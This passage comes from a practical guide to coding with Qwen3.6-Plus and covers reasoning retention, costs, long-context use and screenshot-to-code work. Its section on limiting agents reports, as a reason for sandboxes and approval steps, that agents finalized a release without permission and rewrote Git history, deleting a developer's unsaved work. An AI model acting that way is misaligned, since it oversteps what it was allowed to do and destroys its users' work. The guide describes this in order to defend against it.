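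The option makes no difference in the voucher job, which has one user message. If the programmer then writes, "Now do the same for gift cards," the model's context by default still includes its edits and the test results, but not its reasoning for restoring `cart.py`.

Alibaba Cloud's API guide, *深度思考* ("Deep thinking"), describes the default less precisely and omits the exception for the latest message. The launch post includes it, and *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for Qwen3.6, citing the Qwen team's documentation for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

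According to the guide, the harness has to send the earlier reasoning back in the `reasoning_content` field. If it doesn't, the API returns no error, so a user can turn the option on and not notice that it has no effect. The guide covers only OpenAI's Chat Completions format and Alibaba's DashScope format. Claude Code uses Anthropic's format, so the option may not be available to its users.

#### What it costs

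Alibaba bills the retained reasoning as input. Suppose a session has 20 user messages, the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and each message takes one call. The last prompt then contains the reasoning from 19 earlier messages:

19 × 2,000 = 38,000 tokens

Over the whole session, the option adds:

2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 2,000 × 190 = 380,000 input tokens

An agent usually makes many calls per message and sends the retained reasoning with each one. At ten calls per message, this would add 3.8 million tokens.

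Alibaba Cloud nevertheless said at launch that the option can reduce total token use "in many cases", because the model repeats less of its reasoning. In the 20-message example, shorter reasoning alone could not reduce the total. Even if the model wrote no reasoning after the first message, it would save 19 × 2,000 = 38,000 tokens, but resending the first 2,000 tokens in 19 later prompts would add the same number. The total can fall only if the model also needs fewer calls or writes less in other ways. This is possible, since each avoided call saves an entire prompt, often tens of thousands of tokens.

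The option could lower the bill more easily than the token count, because output costs six times as much as input at Alibaba's base prices in Beijing. In the one-call example, it would break even if the later reasoning shrank by two thirds, from 2,000 to about 670 tokens per message. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a slightly smaller reduction for Qwen3-8B, a small older model. The model wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when it could not see its earlier reasoning, and about 3,600 when it could.

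This calculation ignores caching, which can change the result. A server can save its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins the same way. Removing old reasoning changes the text partway through, so the server has to process everything after that point again. In Wisznia and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on simulated science tasks, dropping the reasoning required 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it when the server could reuse all its earlier work, and 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing.

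#### Whether it improves the results

There doesn't seem to be any published test of `preserve_thinking` on coding tasks with Qwen3.6-Plus. Tests of other models give mixed results:

- Wisznia and colleagues found that dropping earlier reasoning reduced correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points on questions that require facts from several documents. They tested three small Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On the science tasks it made no clear difference to the Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b did much better without its old reasoning, solving 20 of 88 tasks instead of 3.
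- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3 models by about 2 to 5 percent on a test of tool use over several turns.
- *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports no benefit for a Qwen model in simulated social conversations. It scored 8.01 with its reasoning preserved and 8.19 without, a difference small enough to be chance.
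- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) is the only one of the four to cover software engineering. It reports that the MiniMax-M2 model did better when it kept its reasoning, with particularly large gains on such tasks.

Wisznia and colleagues removed all earlier reasoning, including the reasoning between tool calls that Qwen3.6-Plus keeps by default. The MiniMax test did much the same. Turning on `preserve_thinking` would therefore probably have a smaller effect than these results suggest.

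Wisznia and colleagues also ran Qwen3.7-Plus, the direct successor to Qwen3.6-Plus, on 159 pairs of science runs. It succeeded 91 times using 2,254 calls when it kept its earlier reasoning, and 87 times using 1,887 calls when it didn't. They left this comparison out of their main analysis, so it deserves little weight, but it doesn't support the idea that keeping the reasoning saves calls.

There is no reason to switch the option on for a job with one request. For a long session, a team could compare the bills and results with it on and off. A cheaper alternative is to have the model write its main decisions and reasons in a notes file, which it can reread under either setting.

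### Limiting what the agent can do

In 90.5 percent of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalized a software release without permission. In another, an agent rewrote the history in Git, the program that stores a project's versions, and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved there.

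A separate branch, Git's term for a parallel version of the project, keeps the agent's edits out of the main version until someone merges them:

```bash
git switch -c fix-voucher
```

A branch would not have prevented the deletion, because it is in the same repository and an agent with full access can damage the rest of it. The developer should commit all work first and keep a copy on a server where the agent cannot overwrite it.

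Running the agent in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, limits any damage to a copy of the project. The sandbox should hold no passwords for live databases, hosting accounts or package registries, so that the agent cannot, for example, deploy the wrong page to a live shop.

The harness should also require approval for risky commands, such as publishing, pushing to a shared repository or deleting files outside the project. Telling the model not to run them isn't enough, since the most common complaint in the developer sessions was that instructions weren't followed. A limit on steps or spending stops an agent that keeps retrying. In the lucky passes that Sahoo and colleagues identified, each round of blind retries wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the best runs.

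Before merging, someone should run all the tests on a fresh copy of the branch. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.6-27B wrote out a patch by hand and miscounted its lines. The submitted file was cut short and the build failed, although the code had compiled in the agent's own environment.

The reviewer can then list the changes to the tests separately, assuming that the main branch is called `main` and the tests are in a folder called `tests`:

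```bash
git diff main...fix-voucher -- tests/
```

For the voucher fix, this should show one new test and no changes to the older test. The reviewer should also check what the fix relies on elsewhere in the code. This one works only if `cart_total` always subtracts the voucher, so the reviewer should look at every call to `cart_total` or `amount_due` before merging.

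## Using the 1M-token context on a large codebase

Putting the whole codebase into the prompt is usually a poor way to start looking for every call to `cart_total`. Qwen3.6-Plus's one-million-token window is large enough to do this for many projects, but long prompts are expensive and there is little evidence of how well the model uses them.

### How much code fits

The two voucher functions average roughly ten tokens per line, a fair working assumption for ordinary code. At that rate, a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines, but the model's output and the task history also have to fit in the context.

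Alibaba Cloud accepts up to 983,616 input tokens when the model's reasoning is on. An input that long leaves only 16,384 tokens of the window for everything the model writes. The longest reply, which OpenRouter also lists, is 65,536 tokens, and the reasoning has a separate limit of 81,920. A cautious budget reserves space for both:

| Use | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Context window | 1,000,000 |
| Longest reply | −65,536 |
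| Longest reasoning | −81,920 |
| Instructions and tool descriptions (assumed) | −20,000 |
| Search results, edits and test output (assumed) | −130,000 |
| Left for code | 702,544 |

About 700,000 tokens remain, enough for 70,000 lines of code at 10 tokens per line. The estimate varies with coding style, and the same space holds 100,000 lines at 7 tokens per line or about 47,000 at 15. Turning on `preserve_thinking` would also use some of that space.

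| Size of project | Tokens at 10 per line | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lines | 50,000 | Easily |
| 20,000 lines | 200,000 | Yes, but it would fill Claude Code's default window |
| 70,000 lines | 700,000 | Just |
| 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 | No, since nothing is left for the work |
| Django (about 620,000 lines at this rate) | 6.2 million | No |

The figure for Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python, comes from *Stratum* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents. A developer can count the lines of a Python project with this command:

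```bash
git ls-files -z '*.py' | xargs -0 cat | wc -l
```

### Why long inputs take so much computation

Ordinary attention compares each token with every token before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer for an input of n tokens. Going from 200,000 tokens to a million, five times the length, raises the number of comparisons per layer 25-fold, from 20 billion to 500 billion. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the input's length, so attention makes up a larger share of the total as the input gets longer.

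Linear attention avoids the comparisons by rearranging the sum. For each token, the model computes a query (what the token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). Ordinary attention matches the current query against every earlier key and uses the results to weight the values. Linear attention uses a simpler kind of match, which allows the same step as replacing 3 × 7 + 5 × 7 with (3 + 5) × 7:

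v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query q, so the model can keep it as a fixed-size running total and add each new token without reprocessing earlier ones. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A total of fixed size, however, cannot preserve every detail of a million tokens. An exact function name from early in the input may become hard to recover as the model reads more. Hybrid designs keep some layers of ordinary attention, which can still look up individual tokens. Alibaba has not confirmed whether Qwen3.6-Plus keeps its predecessor's mix, in which about one layer in four uses ordinary attention. If it does, it makes about a quarter of the comparisons that a model with only ordinary attention would, though their number still grows with the square of the input length.

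### How well the model uses a long input

A context window limits how much text a model can accept, but the model may still fail to find and combine the relevant parts. The main independent figure for this ability in Qwen3.6-Plus comes from AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote 100 questions about document sets that average about 100,000 tokens. Answering each question requires facts from several documents, for example by comparing financial results across company reports. People who tried the questions typically got 40 to 60 percent right on their first attempt. The documents include legal texts and academic papers but no code.

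Published scores for Qwen3.6-Plus differ. Design for Online, a model comparison website, quoted 69.7 percent in May 2026, while OpenRouter's page showed 78.3 percent in November. Alibaba says the model is still the April version, but the grading has changed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language model that grades the answers, and in September it corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key. These changes probably explain most of the difference. Kimi K3, the leader in November, scored 88.7 percent according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, about ten points above the higher Qwen3.6-Plus score.

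The score covers only a tenth of the advertised window, and it may not carry over to code. Artificial Analysis expected AA-LCR results to track how well models understand large codebases, but *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested 26 models on several kinds of long-input task. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the models' ranking on code was almost unrelated to their ranking on retrieval (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings) or on multi-step reasoning (0.17).

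When Huang and colleagues extended ATLAS's range from 128,000 to a million tokens, the models' overall scores fell by 24.3 percent on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 percent, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5 percent. Some of the average loss comes from models that never saw the full text, because the team cut out the middle of the input when a test was too long for a model's window. But each score averages over all the lengths in its range, so performance at a million tokens is probably worse than the average drop suggests.

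Performance fell less on code than on most tasks. Several models lost more than 40 percent on retrieval or question answering, but many lost less on code. This is mildly encouraging for Qwen3.6-Plus, though Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its closest relative among the models discussed in the results, trailed the leaders at a million tokens by more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

Accuracy on a long input depends on the task at least as much as on the length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of the small Qwen3-8B on three tasks with up to 28,000 tokens of input. The model found a fact at a fixed position every time. When it had to identify the most common words, its accuracy fell to 90 percent at 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a variable through six steps, its accuracy was down to about 30 percent at only 16,000. Qwen3.6-Plus should do far better, but it will probably still be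 less reliable at following a discount through six functions, which resembles the third task, than at finding the definition of `cart_total`, which resembles the first.

Alibaba's own coding results don't show how well Qwen3.6-Plus uses its full 1M-token context. According to the notes in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, the company ran the SWE-bench tests with a window of 200,000 tokens and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with 256,000. On WideSearch, a web research benchmark, it also used 256,000 and deleted old tool results once the prompt passed 208,896 tokens. Alibaba claims records for "precise information extraction from ultra-long contexts", but the notes do not describe the tests behind that claim.

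### Loading everything or searching

Most coding agents do not load the whole project. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses such as OpenHands rely on commands to list files, search their text and open the promising ones, narrowing the search step by step.

This works because a typical change involves a small part of the code. Zhang and colleagues split repositories into short pieces and labelled the ones relevant to real bug reports and feature requests. On average, each request required edits to about 10 pieces. In a smaller set, where the labels also covered code and documents worth reading, the average was 41. That set had about 27,000 pieces per repository, although this count combines several versions of each project.

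The search method matters. Some tools use embeddings, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers so that a program can find pieces with similar meanings. On conventional code-search tasks, Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 96.9 percent of the relevant pieces among its first 100 results. When the task was to find the code to edit for a bug report or feature request, the figure was only 48 percent. Further training on similar requests raised it to 66.4 percent, which would still leave out about a third of the necessary code.

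Plain text search by an agent has an advantage here because the agent can read a result and try another term. In *ContextBench* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents running GPT-5, simple shell commands recovered much of the code the agents needed, while more elaborate search systems added overhead and sometimes found less. Neither benchmark shows whether loading the whole repository would have led to better fixes, so the case for searching rests partly on cost.

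In Hu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 38 steps and 1.5 million input tokens per task in OpenCode. If each step had also included 700,000 tokens of code, the total would have been about 28 million. A model that already has all the code might need fewer steps, but it would have to finish in about two to use as few tokens.

However, if another file in the shop calls the voucher `promo_amount`, a search for "voucher" will miss it. The agent may find the file later by following the function calls, but this takes more steps. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) reports that agents can generally make up for a poor start by using more tool calls, tokens and time. If the agent doesn't notice that it missed the file, its fix will be incomplete.

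Replacing the code with a summary is risky. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 45 questions about how 15 classes (units of code that group data and functions) behave. It got 60 percent right from the source code and about 9 percent from written summaries. The summaries did not lead to any right answers that the source code had not. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A summary can still help the agent decide which files to open.

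A sensible approach is to let the agent search first, then load a whole module, such as all the payments code, when the connections within it matter. Loading the entire project makes more sense for a single broad question, such as where the code handles money inconsistently, than for a job with dozens of calls.

### What it costs

OpenRouter lists Qwen3.6-Plus at $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens. Input that the server has already processed and cached costs $0.0325 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input rate. Writing it to the cache costs $0.40625 per million tokens.

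Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each one reads 200,000 tokens, 10 million in all. Without caching, the input costs:

10 × $0.325 = $3.25

If the first call stores the whole prompt and the other 49 reuse it, the cost is:

0.2 × $0.40625 + 9.8 × $0.0325 = $0.40

Real savings are smaller because every call adds new text and some calls miss the cache. OpenRouter reports that customers pay an average of $0.175 per million input tokens, which is what they would pay if about half of their input came from the cache. At that average, the same job would cost $1.75.

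#### The surcharge above 256,000 tokens

OpenRouter's page shows a single input price, but Alibaba charges more for long prompts. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the number of input tokens in a request determines the price of every token in it. In Beijing, a prompt of 256,000 tokens costs 0.51 yuan, but one of 257,000 costs 2.06 yuan because the rate for the whole prompt rises from 2 to 8 yuan per million tokens. The output rate also rises, from 12 to 48 yuan. In Singapore, rates below the threshold are nearly twice as high as in Beijing, and above it the input rate quadruples and the output rate doubles.

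OpenRouter's price also appears to be a discount. Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba's own price as $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, and a copy of OpenRouter's page from May marks the lower rates as 35 percent off. The reseller page WaveSpeedAI's *qwen/qwen3.6-plus* lists $2.00 per million input tokens above the threshold, before its own discount, which matches Alibaba's fourfold increase. The input for 50 calls would then cost:

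| Prompt size and price | Without caching | Nearly all cached |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens at $0.325 | $3.25 | $0.40 |
| 200,000 tokens at $0.50 | $5.00 | $0.62 |
| 700,000 tokens at $2.00 | $70.00 | $8.61 |

Before sending long prompts through OpenRouter, it is worth making one test request to check the charge. In Claude Code, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONTEXT_TOKENS` to 250000 instead of the full million should keep most prompts below the threshold.

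For long inputs, Qwen3.6-Plus is no longer an obvious bargain even among Alibaba's own models. These are Beijing list prices in yuan per million tokens, with input before output:

| Model | Up to 256,000 input tokens | Above 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 / 12 | 8 / 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2 / 8 | 6 / 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 |
| Qwen4-Max | 10 / 30 | 10 / 30 |

Above the threshold, the newest flagship costs only a quarter more than Qwen3.6-Plus for input and considerably less for output. Qwen3.7-Plus, the direct successor to Qwen3.6-Plus, costs the same or less in every pricing category.

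#### Getting the cached price

Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes two kinds of caching. Implicit caching is automatic and typically charges 20 percent of the input price for reused text, but Alibaba does not guarantee a cache hit. For explicit caching, the harness marks the text to store. Storing it costs 125 percent of the input price and each reuse costs 10 percent, so explicit caching saves money by the second call, when the total is 135 percent, compared with 200 percent for sending the text twice without caching.

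An explicit cache expires after five minutes without use. If a programmer spends ten minutes reviewing an edit, the next call has to store the prompt again. At OpenRouter's rates, that call costs 8 cents for 200,000 tokens instead of less than 1 cent.

The server can reuse a cached prompt only up to the first point where the new prompt differs. A harness loses most of the benefit if it puts the current time or a changing list of files near the beginning, or if it changes the order of its tool descriptions. Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices* recommends starting Claude Code with `--exclude-dynamic-system-prompt-sections`, which moves the changing parts out of the system prompt. OpenCode adds the cache markers automatically when it uses Alibaba's Anthropic-format endpoint.

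Alibaba lists caching as supported for `qwen3.6-plus` but not for the dated version, `qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02`. A team that pins the dated version to get reproducible results may pay full price for every token. The dated version also has a limit of one million tokens per minute instead of five million, which allows only one prompt a minute that nearly fills the context window.

### What the traffic on OpenRouter shows

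Use of the model was about as input-heavy on release day, 2 April, as during the preview. OpenRouter counted 37.6 billion prompt tokens, 359 million reasoning tokens and 240 million completion tokens on the free version that day.

Those last two numbers don't fit OpenRouter's definitions. It describes completion tokens as the total length of the output, which should include reasoning, yet the reasoning count is higher. The preview's figures have the same problem, with 84.3 million reasoning tokens against about 70 million completion tokens. If the two counts are separate, the model generated 599 million tokens on 2 April and processed about 63 prompt tokens for each one. If they overlap completely, it generated 359 million and the ratio is about 105 to 1. Dividing prompt tokens by completion tokens alone gives 157 to 1, which is too high in either case.

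Without caching, input would make up most of the bill even at the lowest ratio. At OpenRouter's current prices, that day's input would have cost about $12,200 and the output at most $1,200. If all the input had been billed at the cached price, the two would have cost about the same.

CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), an article republished by a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that the model set a record on OpenRouter two days after its release, with more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day. The free version alone accounted for 4.6 trillion tokens that week. The record measures use of a free model, not its quality. The copy of OpenRouter's page from May shows 277 billion tokens a week for the paid version, about 6 percent of the free version's first-week total. Some users may have moved to newer models by then, but the price was probably a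 large part of the initial appeal.

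## Turning screenshots and wireframes into frontend code

A picture of an interface shows only what is visible at one moment, so a model that turns it into code has to guess the rest. Alibaba says Qwen3.6-Plus can work from screenshots, prototypes and mockups, but there is little evidence of how well it does this.

### From picture to working page

Web pages combine three kinds of code: HTML for the content and its structure, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*, reviewed 150 systems that turn images into code and divided the work into six stages. For a hand-drawn login page, the stages might look like this:

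| Stage | In the login sketch | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | Read the words "Email", "Password" and "Log in" | The model misreads a label |
| Component recognition | Identify two text fields, a button and a link | The model misses the link or invents a "Sign up" button |
| Layout reasoning | Group the fields into one form and centre it | The parts are right but end up in the wrong places |
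| Code planning | Decide whether to reuse the site's existing components | The model designs a new button that matches nothing else |
| Code generation | Write the HTML, CSS and JavaScript | The button looks right but does nothing |
| Verification | Render the page, compare it with the sketch and correct it | The model overlooks a difference |

A model like Qwen3.6-Plus can write code directly from an image, so it may not go through the first five stages separately. The list is still useful for working out where a mistake came from. Layout reasoning is particularly difficult because an image doesn't show the containers that group the elements on a page, and those containers determine how the page rearranges on a smaller screen.

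The last stage depends on the harness, which has to open the page in a browser, take a screenshot and return it to the model as an image. If the harness returns only text, the model revises the page without seeing how it looks. A quick way to check that the model receives the image is to ask it about a detail that appears only in the screenshot.

### What each kind of picture leaves out

| Input | What it shows | What the user should add |
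|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The finished look of one state at one screen size | Other screen sizes, menus and error messages that were not open, and the original image files |
| Hand-drawn wireframe | The rough arrangement | Colours, fonts, spacing and the exact text |
| Mockup | The intended look | What happens when someone clicks, types or makes a mistake |

Several screenshots can fill some of the gaps. Screenshots of the login page before and after a failed attempt show where the error message goes, but the developer still has to specify what triggers it. Designs made in Figma, a widely used design program, also come with a file that lists the layers, exact colours and image files.

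### A worked example

Suppose the online shop needs a login page, and a designer has sketched a heading, two fields, a button and a "Forgot password?" link. The request to the model could be:

```text
Build the login page in sketch.png.
- Use the colours, fonts and button style already in src/styles.
- The text is "Log in", "Email", "Password" and "Forgot password?".
  Do not add other elements.
- Centre the form. It must work on screens 320 to 1440 pixels wide.
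- If the login fails, show "Email or password is incorrect"
  and keep the email address in its field.
- Give every field a visible label. The page must work without a mouse.
- Render the page at 320 and 1440 pixels, compare it with the sketch
  and correct the differences.
- List everything you could not read or had to guess.
```

The last line matters because a list of guesses is easier to review than the code.

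A page can match the picture and still be badly built. These two versions of the email field could look identical on a screen 1,440 pixels wide:

```html
<!-- Fixed coordinates -->
<div style="position:absolute; left:560px; top:300px">Email</div>
<input style="position:absolute; left:560px; top:324px; width:320px">

<!-- Flexible layout, with size and position in a shared stylesheet -->
<label for="email">Email</label>
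<input id="email" type="email" autocomplete="username" required>
```

With fixed coordinates, the field always starts 560 pixels from the left edge. On a phone 390 pixels wide, that is 170 pixels past the right edge of the screen. The code also doesn't connect the word "Email" to the field, so a screen reader, which reads pages aloud for blind users, may not announce what the field is for.

A short script can catch both problems. This one uses Playwright, a tool that operates a browser automatically, with its plugin for the Python test program pytest:

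```python
import pytest
from playwright.sync_api import expect

URL = "http://localhost:3000/login"

@pytest.mark.parametrize("width", [320, 768, 1440])
def test_no_sideways_scrolling(page, width):
    page.set_viewport_size({"width": width, "height": 800})
    page.goto(URL)
    assert page.evaluate(
        "document.documentElement.scrollWidth <= window.innerWidth")

def test_failed_login(page):
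    page.goto(URL)
    page.get_by_label("Email").fill("ana@example.com")
    page.get_by_label("Password").fill("wrong")
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Log in").click()
    expect(page.get_by_text("Email or password is incorrect")).to_be_visible()
    expect(page.get_by_label("Email")).to_have_value("ana@example.com")
```

The second test needs a test server that rejects this password. It finds the fields by their labels, so it also fails if the labels are not connected. A person should check the rest:

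| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Layout | Go through the sketch element by element and note anything missing, added or moved |
| Responsiveness | Look at the page at 320 pixels, since overlapping elements don't always cause sideways scrolling |
| Interaction | Try a correct login, an empty field and a double click on the button |
| Accessibility | Move through the page with the Tab key, enlarge the text and check that it stands out from the background |
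| Maintainable code | Search for fixed coordinates, one-off colours and copies of components the site already has |

Another AI agent could click through the page instead. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *InterWebCoder* on generated versions of 102 websites. The checking agent took an average of 214 seconds per page and succeeded 65.8 percent of the time. Some failures may have been real faults in the pages, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent itself was wrong. But a script takes seconds and applies the same checks each time, so it is a better choice for behaviour the team can specify in advance.

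### What QwenWebBench measures

QwenWebBench is Alibaba's internal benchmark for frontend code. According to the notes in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, its English and Chinese tasks cover seven categories: web design, web apps, games, SVG (a format for drawings written as code), data visualization, animation and 3D. A program renders each result, and a multimodal model judges whether the code and the appearance are correct. Alibaba converts the judgments into Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess.

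The "visual" part of the benchmark is the judge's assessment of the finished page. Nothing in this description indicates that the tasks start from images, and Alibaba describes the benchmark under "Language" rather than "Vision Language", which suggests that the tasks are written requests. A high rating is therefore probably weak evidence that a model can turn a screenshot into code.

Softgen, a company that sells an AI app builder, quotes ratings of 1501.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 1517.9 for "Claude 4.5", presumably Claude Opus 4.5, the Claude model in Alibaba's notes. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 16.2 points gives Qwen3.6-Plus an expected share of wins of:

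1 / (1 + 10^(16.2/400)) = 1 / 2.098 ≈ 0.48

The model would thus win about 48 of 100 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. That is close to even, and the launch notes give neither the number of comparisons nor a margin of error, so the difference could be chance. Some pages get the order wrong, including AI Productivity, which reports that Qwen3.6-Plus leads the benchmark with a score of 1502.

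A later table, in a copy of the model card for the small Qwen3.6-27B (Hugging Face's *QXA/Qwen3.6-27B*), lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 1536 points, 18 more than in the figures for Qwen3.6-Plus. Elo-style ratings depend on which models took part and how they did against one another, so a new set of comparisons can shift them all, even if the Claude model hasn't changed. Comparing Qwen3.6-Plus's 1501.7 from one table with Claude's 1536 from the other would therefore be misleading, because it would roughly double the gap.

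Differences within one table are more meaningful, especially large ones. In the model card, Qwen3.6-27B scores 1487 points and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scores 1186, so the newer model would be expected to win about 85 percent of comparisons between them. By Alibaba's own measure, frontend work improved a lot between the two generations.

Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, provides some outside support for Qwen3.6-Plus's general frontend ability. It placed the model seventh in its Code Arena in April 2026, with 1476 points. Newer models had scored higher by June, when Arena (2026) gave Qwen3.7-Max 1537 points and Claude Opus 4.7 1567 for web development. Arena has a separate ranking for pages built from images, which is more relevant to screenshot work.

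### What independent studies found

Qwen3.6-Plus doesn't seem to have a published independent score on any task that turns a design into code. The closest evidence comes from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, and from the much larger and newer Qwen3.8-Max. None of the studies below starts from hand-drawn wireframes, so they are a better guide to screenshots and mockups.

#### Appearance

Models have been good at copying the look of ordinary pages for some time. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) reports scores on Design2Code, a set of 484 real web pages, averaged over measures such as text, position and colour. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.1 out of 100, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 91.2. Both scores are near the maximum, so the test no longer separates models well. On ScreenBench, a harder set, the two models scored 75.7 and 80.7.

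*UIBenchKit* (Le, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and five methods on 832 page designs and found that measures of overall similarity can miss layout errors. Comparing individual elements was more informative. *LongWebBench* (2026) reports that even the best models achieve only moderate structural accuracy on long pages. Splitting a long screenshot into several images often helped a little, especially with Claude models.

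#### The quality of the code

*Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 213 Figma designs, each provided as an image and a design file. It measured how closely the pages matched the designs and how the models wrote the code. The table shows three of the models and, for comparison, a plugin that converts the design file mechanically.

| | Visual similarity (1 = identical) | Elements with absolute positions | Elements with meaningful tags | One-off style values |
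|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 14% | 15% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 11% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 1% | 36% | 1% |
| Conversion plugin | 0.62 | 58% | 0% | 25% |

Other software and later developers use meaningful tags, such as `header` or `section`, to identify what each part of the page is for. GPT-5 produced the closest match of the ten models, but its code had far more fixed positions and one-off values than the code from Llama 4 Scout, whose pages looked much less like the designs. The plugin had the smallest pixel-by-pixel error in the study and positioned more than half of its elements absolutely, like the first version of the email field above. You therefore can't tell from a close match whether the page will work on a phone. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

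The design file is still worth supplying. With Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, similarity rose from 0.57 with the picture alone to 0.69 with both the picture and the file. The share of absolute positions also rose, from almost zero to about 3 percent, which seems a small drawback. It probably helps to ask the model to take colours, text and images from the file but not coordinates.

#### Behaviour

Interaction is the weakest point in the 2026 studies. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RefCraft*, gave nine models 300 tasks such as building a new page with the colours of one website and the layout of another. Each model worked in OpenCode, where it could render its page and revise it. Averaged over the nine models, the scores out of 100 were:

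| Aspect of the page | Score |
|---|---|
| Colours | 92.4 |
| Layout | 83.1 |
| Components | 82.2 |
| Typography | 76.1 |
| Overall visual character | 58.8 |
| Interaction | 43.6 |

In one task, Grok 4.6 built a music sequencer that followed the reference pictures but did not save the user's edits. Such faults are hard to find just by looking at the page. When the team gave its automatic judge only screenshots, without browser measurements or records of clicks, the judge could not assess 437 of the 918 core functions, up from 26.

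GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 52.12, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 48.95. These scores probably understate the quality of the pages, because each task's score is the lowest of three: the share of requirements met, the weakest core function and how well the page followed the references. On the share of requirements alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.68. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. They did not test Qwen3.6-Plus and used it only to generate some of the reference pages.

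#### Repeated changes

Most frontend work consists of changing existing pages. In *MT-Web2Code*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) damaged finished web pages and asked 13 models to repair them over five rounds. On 53 pages, each model had to rebuild one missing region per round from a picture of it. On the other 49, it had to fix three small defects per round, such as a wrong colour or margin, with red boxes marking their positions.

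Qwen3.5-Plus came fourth in rebuilding regions with 62.8 points, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash with 65.5, and second in fixing small defects with 83.3, behind Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro with 83.5. Qwen3.6-Plus is probably at least as good, since Alibaba presents it as an upgrade in coding and vision, but this is a guess.

Most models scored above 95 for leaving the rest of the page intact when making small fixes, but no model scored above 66 when rebuilding a region. Some of the larger models changed the layout of the whole page despite instructions not to.

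Errors also accumulated. Li and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 twice. Its quality stayed about the same when each round started from a correct page, but clearly fell when each round started from its own previous result. It makes sense to correct each region before asking for the next one and to save every accepted version in Git. After each change, the reviewer should compare the whole page, not just the part meant to change.

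#### What improves the result

Giving the model exact information about the picture helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Widgets to UI Code*, used ordinary software to extract the text and up to eight main colours from screenshots of widgets (small interface elements such as status cards). They gave the model this information with the image and had it work out the layout before writing the code. On 1,000 widgets, all six models tested, including Qwen3.5-Plus, reproduced text and colours better this way than with a single plain request. For the login page, the user can get part of this benefit by typing out the exact text and colour codes.

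A general description of the picture helps less reliably. When Li and colleagues added captions to the pictures of missing regions, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.3 points, but Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost more than four. The captions may have caused those two models to miss details in the image.

Revising a page after rendering it seems to help as well. In RefCraft, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 47.4 for the first version to 52.1 for the final one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 30.7 to 37.1. The models also made more tool calls along the way, so seeing the page may not explain the whole gain.

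But models aren't always good at spotting their own mistakes. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tested edits to 3D objects written as code, where a model likewise has to predict how a change will look. Models rarely revised their edits after seeing the rendered object. It helped much more to have a separate reviewer model describe how the result differed from the request. With a stronger model as reviewer, the small Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 50.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 46.8 percent for the far larger Kimi K3 in a single attempt. Web pages are a different task, but a designer can give the same kind of feedback on the login page, such as "the link is above the button, but in the sketch it is below".

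## Reading Alibaba's coding benchmark scores

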